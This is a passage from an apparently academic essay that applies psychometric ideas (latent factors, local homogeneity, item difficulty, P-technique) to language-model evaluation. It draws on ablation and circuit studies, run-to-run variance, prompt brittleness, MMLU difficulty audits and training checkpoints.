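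The two estimation methods often identified different parts as important. The average rank correlation between their scores for heads and MLP blocks was only 0.36. For the same task, the circuits from the two methods had an overlap of 0.23, which is the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks had a higher average overlap, 0.56, so a circuit can depend more on the method than on the task.

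Li and Subramani also followed one language model, OLMo-2-1B, through ten training checkpoints, this time counting only parts that appeared in at least 95% of examples. Reuse was highest during the first 32 billion tokens, at 44% to 67% depending on the task, and mostly fell between 76 billion and 399 billion tokens. For most of this time, the model's accuracy on addition, the colour questions and the science questions was close to chance. A circuit can therefore be consistent before the model can do the task, so consistency alone is poor evidence of a capability.

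The importance of a circuit also changed during training. For the sentences with two names, a larger circuit based on the top 30% of parts had a necessity between 0.50 and 0.70 from 9 billion tokens to the end of the main training stage. After a short final stage on selected text, necessity fell to between 0.09 and 0.13. An ablation result therefore describes one checkpoint and may not hold for a later version of the same language model.

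### Why the two studies differ

The two studies removed very different things. Bair and colleagues zeroed five heads, less than 1% of the heads in any of their language models. The EAP-IG circuit for addition in Llama 3.2 3B contains 57 parts, including all 28 of the network's MLP blocks. Zeroing every MLP block would probably ruin any task, so the lack of specificity in such circuits is hardly surprising. The blocks also inflate reuse, because they make up 28 of the 70 parts in almost every example's circuit.

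The random control also has a problem when a circuit contains all the MLP blocks. Li and Subramani drew the control from parts outside the circuit and matched it by type, so no MLP blocks remained for it. Any control for that circuit must therefore have been milder than the ablation, and the circuit's measured necessity is probably too high. This problem doesn't affect the neuron circuits, because they contain only a tiny fraction of the available neurons.

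The studies also chose their parts differently. Bair and colleagues chose heads by how much accuracy fell when they were disabled, then excluded "universal heads", which affect many tasks. Disabling one universal head in Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy by 81 points in mathematics, 63 in programming and 38 on the general benchmarks. Excluding such heads is reasonable when looking for specialized ones, but it means the study shows that some of the heads behind mathematics are specialized, not that mathematics depends only on specialized heads.

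The two studies also mean different things by "specific". Bair and colleagues removed the mathematics heads and compared the damage to mathematics with the damage to other tasks. Li and Subramani compared the damage that different circuits do to the same task. Suppose mathematics is easily damaged and loses 40 points whether an experimenter removes the mathematics heads or the programming heads, while the general benchmarks lose 1 point either way. The mathematics heads would look specific by Bair and colleagues' comparison but not by Li and Subramani's. The ablation of five random heads makes this less likely for mathematics, but ablating heads that matter for another task would be a stricter control.

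The results also partly agree. When Li and Subramani removed only the parts that belonged to one task's circuit and not to another's, addition lost 95% of its accuracy, while the other tasks lost 25% on average. Arithmetic may be more localized than most abilities.

Studying only heads does not guarantee specificity either. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) reports that removing the heads that matter most for translation also hurt performance on single-language tasks more than removing random heads did. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), researchers searched for heads whose removal made a language model write like people with particular language disorders after brain damage. They succeeded in 38 of 42 settings, according to a text classifier, and human experts agreed with 90% of the classifier's labels on the damaged models' answers. The sets of heads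 behind the different disorders overlapped heavily, even though some of the resulting stories had broken grammar and others were fluent but irrelevant.

That search kept removing heads until the classifier recognized the target disorder. Such a search can find a set of heads whose removal produces a deficit even if the corresponding function has no particular location. One precaution is to group the heads before looking at any task. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) did this using only the network's parameters, and found that removing one group reduced the network's ability to copy patterns from earlier in a text by 94.7%. That group also contained two of the three heads that earlier research had linked to choosing the right name in sentences like the one about the keys.

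The most direct way to settle the disagreement would be to use the regression method to find five heads for each of Li and Subramani's six tasks, zero each set in turn, and measure how much performance drops on all six tasks.

### Claims and the evidence they need

Researchers often describe an ablation as showing much more than it does. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about a network's internal parts by Judea Pearl's three levels of causal questions. Associational claims are about what goes together, interventional claims about what happens on average after a change, and counterfactual claims about what would have happened in one particular case. Evidence at one level doesn't by itself support a claim at a higher level.

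| Claim | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| The activations of these heads differ between right and wrong answers | Observation of many answers |
| Zeroing these heads lowers accuracy on this benchmark | Ablation on the benchmark, with a matched control |
| Without these heads, this particular answer would have been wrong | The same item with and without the ablation, with everything else fixed |
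| These heads are the mechanism for mathematics | Evidence that excludes other sets of parts |
| The result holds for other kinds of problems | Tests on those problems, or assumptions that justify the extension |

Joshi and colleagues applied the three levels to 186 claims in 50 papers and found that readers could interpret about half of the claims as stronger than the evidence supported. For example, authors who had patched some activations wrote that a part of the model "encodes" a concept, or that they had found "the" circuit for a behaviour. The count depends on how strongly a reader interprets such phrases, so it measures ambiguous wording more than false conclusions.

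The word "necessary" is ambiguous in a similar way. Joshi and colleagues argue that an average effect shows only that changing a part is enough to change the output, while necessity is a claim about particular cases. For a fixed network, however, averages can support some claims about particular cases. In one of the ablations of Llama 3.1 8B, zeroing five heads lowered accuracy in school mathematics from 78.5% to 30.1%, so at least 48.4% of the items must have changed from right to wrong. But another replacement value might have given a different result, and further training might have enabled the network to answer correctly without those heads.

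The claim that a circuit is unique is much harder to support. In Li and Subramani's study, the neuron circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an overlap of 0.16, yet their average necessity was 0.49 and 0.50. Two largely different sets of neurons therefore had about an equal claim to be the circuit for that task. They could be two halves of one larger mechanism or two partly independent routes to the answer, and zeroing each set separately can't distinguish these possibilities.

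### From a part to a capability

Borsboom and colleagues denied that Einstein's intelligence caused his answers, because it is a constant. The fixed parameters of a finished language model seemed to raise the same problem. An ablation removes this problem for the ablated part by making it vary. The five heads are either active or set to zero, the rest of the language model stays the same, and the model's score changes with the heads. The heads change before the score does, and the score would have stayed the same if they had not changed. This meets all three criteria for a cause that Borsboom and colleagues took from Mill, within a single examinee.

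However, the intervention varied the output of five heads, and calling this output the capability requires further argument. One difficulty is that patching often changes information about a single item. Ahmad and colleagues found that one or two neurons carried more than half of a language model's preference for "true" over "false". When an experimenter changes such a neuron, the model gives a different verdict but doesn't become better or worse at judging statements. Zeroing a head on every item is closer to changing the examinee, because it has the same effect as permanently deleting the parameters with which the head writes its output.

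Even then, the part may be a precondition for showing the capability. Taking away a short-sighted pupil's glasses may lower the pupil's scores on every written test, although the glasses are not part of the pupil's intelligence. The universal heads may be similar. Without one of them, Llama 3.1 8B repeated sentences from its own reasoning and gave the same function for every programming problem. In two smaller Llama models, Bair and colleagues found single heads whose removal reduced scores to near chance on both a general knowledge benchmark and a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. The researchers think these heads are more likely to help with the multiple-choice format that both benchmarks share than to store knowledge. Someone who had used only the biology questions might have concluded that such a head stores knowledge of biology.

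A latent variable model allows a stricter test, because it predicts how an intervention on the factor should affect each score. With the loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 from the opening example, lowering θ by one unit should lower mathematics by 0.9 standard deviations, coding by 0.8 and general knowledge by 0.6. Zeroing the mathematics heads in Llama 3.1 8B lowered mathematics by about 40 points and the general benchmarks by 1 point, which is far from the predicted pattern. These heads are evidence for a narrower ability, whose effects would mostly belong to the residual e_ij in a one-factor model. A universal head affects more tasks, but removing it left the average of swearing and rhyming unchanged in Llama 3.1 8B.

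A capability should also come in degrees and be able to rise as well as fall. Zeroing heads usually shows only what happens when something is missing. Nguyen and colleagues found that it can also improve scores, but these gains don't look like increases in a general ability. They proved that, in a simplified network, training on two conflicting tasks can produce a head that helps with one and interferes with the other, so removing it lowers one score and raises the other. They don't claim that this explains the gains in real language models, and they note that ablation measures the effect of removing a head, not what the head computes.

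Interventions during training could change an ability across the whole network instead of in a few attention heads. An internal cause found in one language model may not explain why another model scores higher.

### Freiesleben's objection and the realist's replies

Someone who accepts all of this evidence can still deny that a language model has a capability in the test realist's sense. Freiesleben puts the burden of proof on the realist, because inferring an inner attribute from behaviour requires strong evidence. He thinks realism is more plausible for humans, whose reasoning we can at least connect to biological and cognitive mechanisms.

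Freiesleben argues that defining a capability as the behaviour itself would leave the causal account with no causal relations to describe. A language model's answers to reasoning questions don't cause its answers to questions about other people's beliefs, even if the two scores correlate. Only a network of statistical relations would remain, which is essentially what Cronbach and Meehl proposed. A realist could instead accept that benchmarks measure no capabilities in language models. Freiesleben finds this too restrictive, because people find words such as "reasoning" useful for describing and predicting what language models do, whether or not the words name something inside them.

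The better reply is to look for the capability inside the network. Freiesleben accepts that identified mechanisms may partially support realism, but he wants reliable links between internal structures and the behaviour associated with complex capabilities. The mathematics heads are some evidence of such links, since they affect word problems as well as plain sums. But the word problems also require arithmetic, and the two most important heads seem to deal with the numbers in a sum, so this evidence supports realism about arithmetic much more than realism about reasoning.

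A realist can also object that a capability doesn't need a location. Borsboom's definition of validity doesn't limit how many parts the attribute may involve. If mathematical ability depended on every MLP block, it would have no specific circuit but could still be real. The overlapping circuits that Li and Subramani found are therefore evidence against neatly separated capabilities, but not against the existence of capabilities. A weakness of this reply is that a widely distributed capability is much harder to change without changing everything else.

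*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that the question need not have a single answer for a whole network. It describes language models as having a hierarchy of mechanisms, many of them shallow and some organized well enough to justify speaking literally of understanding. A realist could therefore accept that an arithmetic test measures a real ability in Llama 3.1 8B and still withhold judgment about a reasoning benchmark. The case that reasoning is also a real ability in the model would be much stronger if an intervention could raise and lower performance on logic puzzles, planning problems and number series together without changing factual recall.

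## How answers vary across items and repeated runs of one model

Researchers can also learn about a language model without altering it, by asking it the same question many times. Each run can start in a fresh context (a new conversation with no earlier text), whereas Lord and Novick had to imagine brainwashing people between attempts.

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) treats runs in fresh contexts as independent draws from a fixed distribution of answers. This assumption is reasonable for a model on a researcher's own computer, but less safe for a commercial service because the company may change its software between runs.

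### One run or many

Suppose 100 language models have the same position θ on the latent variable, and 70 of them answer an item correctly. As with the people at John's level, either 70 of the models always answer it correctly and the other 30 never do, or each model answers it correctly 70% of the time.

Let p be an examinee's own probability of answering the item correctly. If we write a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the variance of the answers has two parts:

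Var(X) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

The first part is the average variance within an examinee, and the second is the variance between examinees. The table applies the formula to both explanations and to a mixture of them.

| 100 examinees with the same θ | E[p(1 − p)] | Var(p) | Total | Expected number who are right in only one of two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 have p = 1, 30 have p = 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |
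| All have p = 0.7 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 | 42 |
| 50 have p = 0.9, 50 have p = 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 34 |

A single run per examinee gives only the total, which is 0.21 in every row, but a second run makes it possible to tell the rows apart. An examinee is right in exactly one of two runs with probability 2p(1 − p), so half the share of examinees with exactly one correct answer estimates the first part of the total. With 20 runs per examinee, the two groups in the last row can also be told apart, because one averages 18 correct answers and the other 10.

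Repeated runs therefore make local homogeneity testable in language models, although Borsboom and colleagues had good reason to call it untestable in people. If the item response formula holds for each examinee, examinees with the same θ must have the same p on a given item, as in the second row.

Researchers have to estimate θ, and errors in their estimates create small differences in p. On an item with a discrimination of 1.5, a difference of 0.1 in θ changes p by at most about 0.04. A difference between p = 0.70 for one language model and p = 0.73 for another is therefore no evidence against local homogeneity, but a pair in which one always succeeds and the other always fails is strong evidence against it. Passing the test would show that the formula gives the right probabilities for each language model, but not that raising θ in one of them would improve its answers, because θ never changes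 during the test.

### What temperature and wording do to p

The value of p also depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. The network gives every possible next token k a score z_k, and the probability of choosing it at temperature T is

P(k) = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_m exp(z_m / T)

Suppose only two answers are possible and the right one has a score 0.85 higher than the wrong one. The probability of the right answer is 0.85 at temperature T = 0.5, 0.70 at T = 1 and 0.60 at T = 2. This probability approaches 1 as T approaches 0. If the wrong answer had the higher score, the probability of the right one would approach 0 instead.

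At temperature 0, a language model should give the same answer to an item on every run, so its probability of answering correctly should be 0 or 1. The S-shaped curve of item response theory passes through all the values in between, so it can't describe any one model at this setting, though it might still describe a group of them. Whether local homogeneity holds, meaning that the curve describes each individual model, can therefore depend on a setting that the tester chooses. The "examinee" in such a test has to be the network together with its settings.

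The effect of temperature is harder to predict when a language model writes thousands of tokens before it finishes. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) had three language models fix faults in real software, using the 500 tasks of the SWE-Bench-Verified benchmark. Each model worked through a scaffold, a program that lets it read files and run commands. With one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. For Devstral-2, lowering the temperature from 0.2 to 0 made almost no difference (63.5% and 63.8%).

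Temperature 0 did not make the answers fully repeatable. Over ten runs at that setting, Qwen3-32B's score ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they divide up the work, and this occasionally changes which token is most probable. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then tried different solutions.

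Wording raises a similar problem. A language model might always answer a question correctly in seven of ten wordings and always fail in the other three. The probability p of a correct answer is then 0.7 if the tester picks one of the ten wordings at random for each run, but 1 or 0 if the tester always uses the same wording. Before estimating p, a researcher has to decide whether the item is the exact text or the question it expresses.

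In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) changed benchmark questions in ways that should not affect the answer, such as paraphrasing them or adding typos, extra spaces or a persona. Human and automated judges found that 99.8% of the changed questions they checked still contained all the crucial information. For each language model, the researchers divided the variance in correctness into variance between questions and variance between versions of the same question. Differences between versions accounted for up to half of the total variance.

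The worst kind of padding, such as extra characters around the question, lowered Llama 3.1 8B's scores by an average of 21.6 percentage points over six benchmarks, but lowered Claude Opus 4.5's by only 1.9. Typos and other changes to words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's scores more, by 6.5 points. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so their figure for wording also includes any variation between runs of the same text, and they treat it as an upper limit. Running each version several times would separate the effect of wording from that variation.

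### A stable score can hide unstable answers

Some developers report that scores change little between repeated runs. The developers of Jais 3, a family of Arabic language models, ran each model three times on every benchmark. According to *Jais 3* (2026), almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point. The largest variation was on a benchmark with only 100 questions, where the standard deviation averaged 3.1 points.

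These figures are compatible with answers that change a great deal. For one language model and a fixed set of N questions, the standard deviation of the score over runs is

√(E[p(1 − p)] / N)

where the average is now over questions instead of examinees. Suppose that this average is 0.1, which is what we would get if the language model had a p of 0.5 on 40% of the questions and never varied on the rest. The score would then have a standard deviation of 3.2 points on a benchmark with 100 questions, but only 0.3 points on one with 10,000. On a large benchmark, the gains and losses on individual questions nearly cancel out.

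Bjarnason and colleagues' data show the variation on individual tasks more directly. With the second scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt. The table compares its results over five attempts with two extreme cases that have the same average.

| | Solved at least once in five attempts | Solved all five times |
|---|---|---|
| Every task has p = 0.344 | 87.9% | 0.5% |
| Every task has p = 0 or 1 | 34.4% | 34.4% |
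| DeepSWE-preview | 52.9% | 15.5% |

The real language model was between the extremes. The difference between its two figures, 37.4%, is the share of tasks on which it would succeed at least once and fail at least once in five attempts. Whether it "can" solve one of these tasks depends on how many attempts it gets.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found a similar pattern on other benchmarks. Across questions, the probability p of a correct answer closely followed a beta distribution with parameters m and 1 − m, where m is the model's average accuracy. This distribution is U-shaped, with many questions near 0 or 1 and fewer in the middle. Its variance is m(1 − m)/2, so half of the variance in single answers would come from differences between questions and half from inconsistency on the same question. When Wang compared pairs of language models on a code-understanding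 benchmark, inconsistency accounted for more than half of the variance at temperature 0.8 and less than half at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

Variation within one examinee can exceed the differences between examinees. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave coding agents a program that predicts flight delays and asked them to improve it. They ran six combinations of agent and language model 52 times each. The score was the probability that the finished program would rank a late flight above a punctual one. A typical combination's scores had a standard deviation of 0.0107 across runs, while the mean scores of the best and worst combinations differed by only 0.0095. In comparisons using three runs of each combination, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. The agents used hosted language models, so changes by the provider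 may have caused some of the variation.

Consistent answers can still be wrong, since p(1 − p) is zero both when an examinee always succeeds and when it always fails. *When Stability Fails* (2026) describes three language models that selected genes from experimental data by a statistical threshold. They gave nearly identical answers each time, but some of those answers shared no genes with the correct list.

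### Equal scores and different answers

If local homogeneity held, two language models with the same ability would have the same p on every item. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) provides some evidence against this. The paper compares many language models' answers to the 12,032 multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro, which cover 14 subjects. Pairs of models with similar accuracy answered 16% to 66% of the questions differently. Among models with accuracy above 60%, the range was 16% to 38%.

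Yang and Wang conclude that the disagreements between language models are systematic rather than random, because the prompts were fixed and the models always chose the most probable answer. They write that models that each get 7 out of 10 questions right differ in which 7 they get right.

One problem with treating these percentages as a test of local homogeneity is that they count any difference in answers, including two different wrong ones. Two language models could miss the same 30% of questions, pick different wrong options every time, and so disagree on 30% of the benchmark even though they get the same questions right.

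Always choosing the most probable answer exaggerates small differences between models. If one language model gives the right option a probability of 0.51 and another gives it 0.49, with the rest on a single wrong option, the first will always be right and the second always wrong. The models do disagree at that setting, but they would be almost indistinguishable at temperature 1.

Wang, by contrast, found that language models with similar overall accuracy also had similar success rates on individual problems. The data covered the 500 mathematics problems of MATH500, with about 1,000 answers per problem from each model. Wang attributes the similarity to the models' similar training data and methods. The contrast with MMLU-Pro may partly reflect the subject matter, because language models can differ more easily in the facts they have learned than in the mathematics problems they get wrong. But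 Wang judged the similarity from a chart and didn't test whether the remaining differences in p were larger than chance and errors in θ would produce, although data of this kind would be sufficient for such a test.

Replacing one language model with another can change a study's result even when the two are about equally good on average. Yang and Wang had eight language models grade pupils' essays from a trial of a literacy programme. The programme's estimated effect was 0.44 standard deviations with human grades, but ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 with the models' grades. A model that graded one group's essays slightly too harshly could change the estimate with little effect on its overall agreement with the human graders.

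### Difficulty across examinees and processing within one

Another question is why some items are harder than others. In 1983 Susan Embretson distinguished two kinds of research on what a test measures. *Construct representation* concerns the processes, strategies and knowledge that people use to solve the items. *Nomothetic span* concerns how the scores relate to other measures across people.

*The mistuning perception test* illustrates nomothetic span by correlating scores on a hearing test with 11 other measures of musical ability, six from questionnaires and five from listening tests. High correlations would suggest that the tests measure related traits, but they would not explain how a listener notices that a note is out of tune. The correlations among benchmarks across 156 language models are also evidence about nomothetic span, while the ablation of mathematics heads in a single language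 model is evidence about construct representation.

A common way to study construct representation is to predict how difficult items are. As *Evaluating an Automated Number Series Item Generator Using Linear Logistic Test Models* explains, researchers vary the features of items that should make them more demanding and check whether difficulty changes as expected. In its simplest form, the statistical model is

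b_j = β₀ + Σ_k β_k q_jk + ε_j

where b_j is the difficulty of item j, q_jk is the amount of feature k in the item, β_k is the difficulty that one unit of the feature adds, and ε_j is whatever the features miss. For number series, one feature could be the number of rules that a person has to combine.

Item difficulties are usually estimated from the answers of many examinees, so they may not describe how any one examinee processes the items. Suppose half of a group solves problems with one method and half with another. The first half has a 0.9 probability of answering item A correctly and a 0.3 probability for item B, and the second half has the reverse. Both items have an average success rate of 0.6 and will appear equally difficult, although one is harder than the other for every examinee.

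Repeated runs can measure how hard an item is for one language model, as the share of runs in which the model fails. This avoids mixing examinees but doesn't identify the process behind the model's answers. John and his nephew Peter failed the same item for different reasons, and would keep doing so however often they tried it.

The difficulty of an item can also change with its language. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares the difficulty rankings of the same questions in different languages. With the Rasch model, the average rank correlation between languages was only 0.50 for school mathematics problems and 0.52 for the general knowledge questions of MMLU. Noisy estimates seem unlikely to explain this, because difficulties estimated from separate halves of the set of language models agreed well within a language. Translation should preserve the logic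 of a mathematics problem, so much of what makes it hard for language models appears to be something other than its logic.

### An audit of MMLU

*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) applied Embretson's approach to all 14,042 MMLU questions. It estimated each question's difficulty from the answers of 1,000 downloadable language models. Two random halves of the models gave almost the same difficulties (correlation 0.992). Paquin and Jain then tried to predict difficulty from nine features of the text, such as the number of reasoning steps the question seemed to require, the rarity of its words and the density of names.

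The nine features explained 3.57% of the differences in difficulty. A neural network given the whole question and its answer options predicted 12.7%, slightly less than a prediction based only on which of the 57 subjects the question came from (13.5%). These methods therefore could not predict most of the differences in how hard MMLU questions are for language models from the questions' text. The rest may depend on whether the relevant fact was common in the models' training data.

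The features' effects also varied by subject. In science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), questions with a higher density of names tended to be harder, while in other subjects the density of names made no difference. Paquin and Jain suggest that names add constraints to a STEM problem but help a language model recall the answer in other subjects. This difference between subjects was the only one of the nine contrasts that passed their strictest tests. The joint test of all nine was marginal (p = 0.06) once they allowed for the similarity of questions within a subject.

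Paquin and Jain conclude that MMLU mainly measures the retrieval of facts rather than reasoning. Their evidence is fairly weak, because the features they studied explain less than 4% of difficulty, which leaves the sources of the rest largely unknown. They also found that ability in STEM and in other subjects correlated at 0.965 across language models. The two halves of MMLU therefore measure almost the same thing by the standard of nomothetic span, even if different features make their questions hard.

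The 1,000 language models included only 869 distinct ones, from 50 combinations of family and size. Close relatives would therefore often have ended up in both random halves, which makes the high agreement between the halves less reassuring. Results for the whole group also cannot show that any one language model treats names as constraints. To test that, a researcher could add irrelevant names to a STEM question and measure how p changes in one language model over repeated runs.

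### Different circuits for variants of one task

Researchers can look for the processes inside the network. Li and Subramani found that many of the same attention heads and MLP blocks mattered across examples of a task, but their examples mostly shared a format. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, later tested whether a circuit still works when the form of the task changes.

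Researchers created 32 variants of four tasks: choosing the right name in a sentence, remembering which object is in which box, adding numbers, and continuing a repeated sequence. Variants of a task differed in complexity, grammar or subject matter. For example, the question in one variant was about the first object in a list, and in another it was about the eighth. The researchers tested GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, each on the tasks it could do reasonably well.

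For each variant, they found a circuit and measured its faithfulness, which is how much of the network's behaviour remains when only the circuit works normally:

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(none)] / [m(intact) − m(none)]

Here m is how much higher the network scores the right answer than the answer for an altered input. To calculate m(circuit), the researchers replaced all activations outside the circuit with those from the altered input. For m(none), they replaced all the network's activations. If m is 5 for the intact network, −1 with everything replaced and 4 with everything outside the circuit replaced, the circuit's faithfulness is 5/6, or 0.83.

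A circuit transfers to another variant if it works about as well there as that variant's own circuit, allowing for sampling error. The table shows the results for all 136 pairs of variants.

| Task | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | No transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
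| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In Qwen 2.5 7B, the circuit for the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 when the question was about that object but only 0.27 when it was about the eighth. A person would probably consider the two questions to be versions of the same item.

The totals mostly describe one task, since 101 of the 136 pairs involve objects in boxes. All nine pairs of repeated sequences transferred both ways, so the result depends heavily on the task. Transfer in only one direction is also weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than failure in both. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but the circuit for two did not work for three. The longer sum may need every part that the shorter one does, plus a few more.

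The seven pairs with no transfer are the best evidence that a single language model can use different processes for the same task. Even in these pairs, the two circuits had much in common, with a median overlap of 0.45, compared with 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways.

Combining different tasks in one dataset can hide differences in how a model solves them. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about boxes, the usual method returned a single circuit for Llama 3.1 8B, with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Yet the circuits found for each task separately had failed almost completely on the other task. Only 28% of the connections in the mixed circuit belonged to both separate circuits, and most of the rest belonged to just one. A researcher who found one faithful circuit for a whole benchmark could therefore mistake several processes for a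 single ability.

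## Training checkpoints as repeated measurements of one model

Training changes all of a language model's parameters, so developers who save checkpoints can test the same network many times as its abilities grow. Repeated runs of the finished model cannot show what happens when its abilities change, because its parameters stay the same.

### One examinee, many occasions

Cattell's P-technique is a factor analysis of one examinee over many occasions. Each row of the data is an occasion on which that person took all the tests, and a factor describes tests whose scores rise and fall together in that person. The COGITO researchers ran a similar analysis for each participant.

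For a language model, the rows are checkpoints and the columns are benchmarks. The one-factor formula becomes

X_tj = ν_j + λ_j θ_t + e_tj

where t is the checkpoint and ν_j (nu) is the expected score on benchmark j when θ_t is zero. The factor loading λ_j is now the expected difference in score between two checkpoints of one network that are one unit apart on θ. Borsboom and colleagues' objection to constants as causes does not apply here, because θ_t changes during training, but θ_t could still be a mere summary of the scores.

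The best-known source of such data is Pythia, a suite of ten language models that Stella Biderman and colleagues released in 2023. The models have between 14 million and 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. Each training run has 143,000 steps and 154 checkpoints: the untrained network, ten from the first 512 steps, and one after every thousand steps. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added runs with nine new seeds for each of the five smallest sizes, bringing the total for those sizes to 50.

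A table of 154 checkpoints contains less information than 154 independent measurements would, because neighbouring checkpoints are nearly copies of each other. Suppose that each checkpoint's deviation from the overall trend correlates at 0.9 with the previous one's. For estimating an average, the 154 checkpoints then give only about as much information as 154 × (1 − 0.9) / (1 + 0.9) ≈ 8 independent ones.

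### Is an early checkpoint the same examinee?

P-technique assumes that all the rows belong to one individual. This is clearly reasonable for neighbouring checkpoints, since small adjustments turned one into the other. It is less obviously reasonable for the first and last checkpoints. An untrained network and its finished version share an architecture and a history, but they give hardly any of the same answers except by chance.

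Van der Wal and colleagues measured the similarity of answers with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two networks choose the same option on 62.5% of four-option questions, and chance would give 25%, their agreement beyond chance is κ = (0.625 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.5. On two sets of science questions, κ between a checkpoint and its own final version was about 0.5 between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and rose after that. Finished networks that differed only in their seed also had a κ of about 0.5, so a network at step 10,000 agreed with its own final version about as much as two of these finished networks agreed with each other.

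This comparison mixes identity with skill. An early checkpoint's answers differ from the finished network's partly because the checkpoint has learned less, and finished siblings' answers match partly because they get the same questions right. Similar answers are a poor criterion of identity for people too, since a ten-year-old's exam answers are probably closer to a classmate's than to the ones the child would give as an adult. A continuous history seems a better criterion.

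Continuity no longer identifies a single examinee when training branches. For example, a developer can train one copy of a checkpoint on medical text and another on computer code, and both are equally continuous with the original. An analyst can treat them as two examinees with a shared past, as long as the analysis counts the shared checkpoints only once. Branches are also useful for experiments because the copies start out identical, unlike human twins, so any later difference must come from something that happened after the split.

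Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, selected set of examples, such as questions with good answers. It continues with the same network but changes the text and often the goal of training. Benchmarks that improved together while the network was trained on web pages may not do so when it is trained to follow instructions. Li and Subramani found that one circuit lost most of its importance during a short final stage of training, which is a reason for caution. An analyst should therefore fit the stages separately before assuming that one set of factor loadings describes them all.

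### Two scores that rise together

Suppose that a network has these scores at five checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 10 | 22 | 30 | 42 | 50 |
| Coding | 10 | 18 | 30 | 38 | 50 |

The mathematics and coding scores correlate at 0.99. But mathematics rises by 12, 8, 12 and 8 points, while coding rises by 8, 12, 8 and 12, and these changes correlate at −1. Whenever one score rises by more than its average of 10 points, the other rises by less.

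An analyst who used the scores themselves would report an almost perfect general factor, while one who used the changes would report a trade-off between the two subjects, whose gains add up to 20 points at each step. Both calculations are correct, but the first mainly reflects that both scores rise. Any two things that grow over the same period, such as a child's shoe size and vocabulary, will correlate in this way.

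However, the trend could itself come from a shared ability. If that ability improved steadily, both scores would rise together, but the correlation between their changes would not be affected. So neither the correlation of 0.99 between the scores nor the correlation of −1 between their changes shows whether the scores depend on a shared ability.

### Differencing and dynamic factor models

Differencing means analysing the changes X_tj − X_(t−1)j instead of the scores. It turns steady growth into a constant, which cannot correlate with anything. It also makes measurement error more prominent. If each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the error in the change has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2 ≈ 2.1 points. A real gain of 2 points between checkpoints would be smaller than that. With closely spaced checkpoints, differencing may leave little except noise.

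A dynamic factor model keeps the trend and tries to explain it. It adds a second equation to the one-factor formula:

θ_t = c + φ θ_(t−1) + ζ_t

Here φ (phi) is the share of the previous value that carries over, c is a constant added at each step, and ζ_t (zeta) is a random disturbance. With c = 2, φ = 0.8 and no disturbances, an ability that starts at 0 rises to 2, then 3.6, then 4.88, and eventually levels off at 10, much like an ordinary learning curve. If φ is 1, the ability never levels off, and the disturbances accumulate.

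This makes a single-factor model easier to refute. If both loadings are positive, a rise in θ should raise both the mathematics and the coding score, whether the rise is part of the long trend or a brief spurt. Changes in the two scores should therefore correlate positively, or not at all if θ grows without disturbances. A reliable correlation of −1 would contradict the model. Four changes are far too few to establish such a correlation, but a run with 154 checkpoints could test for it reasonably well.

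### Does the test measure the same thing throughout?

A single θ for the whole run makes sense only if a benchmark measures the same attribute at every checkpoint. Borsboom and Dolan write this condition as the equality of two distributions, which in the notation used here is

P(X_tj | θ_t = x) = P(X_tj | θ_t = x, T = t)

Two checkpoints with the same θ must have the same distribution of scores, however far apart they are in training. Borsboom and Dolan point out that this condition does not restrict how θ changes over time. A model can therefore meet the condition while it is learning, even though learning violates stationarity.

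Multiple-choice tests probably violate it early in training. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained copies of a small language model on a mixture of news and MMLU exam questions. When the mixture contained few exam questions, most copies scored near 0% on MMLU, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because they did not answer in the required format.

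Suppose a network knows the answers to 40% of the questions and guesses the rest from four options. It would get 0.40 + 0.60 / 4 = 55% right if it always used the format. If it uses the format 10% of the time at one checkpoint and 90% at a later one, its score rises 44 points, from 5.5% to 49.5%, even though it has learned no new facts. A benchmark like this mostly measures use of the format early in training and knowledge later on.

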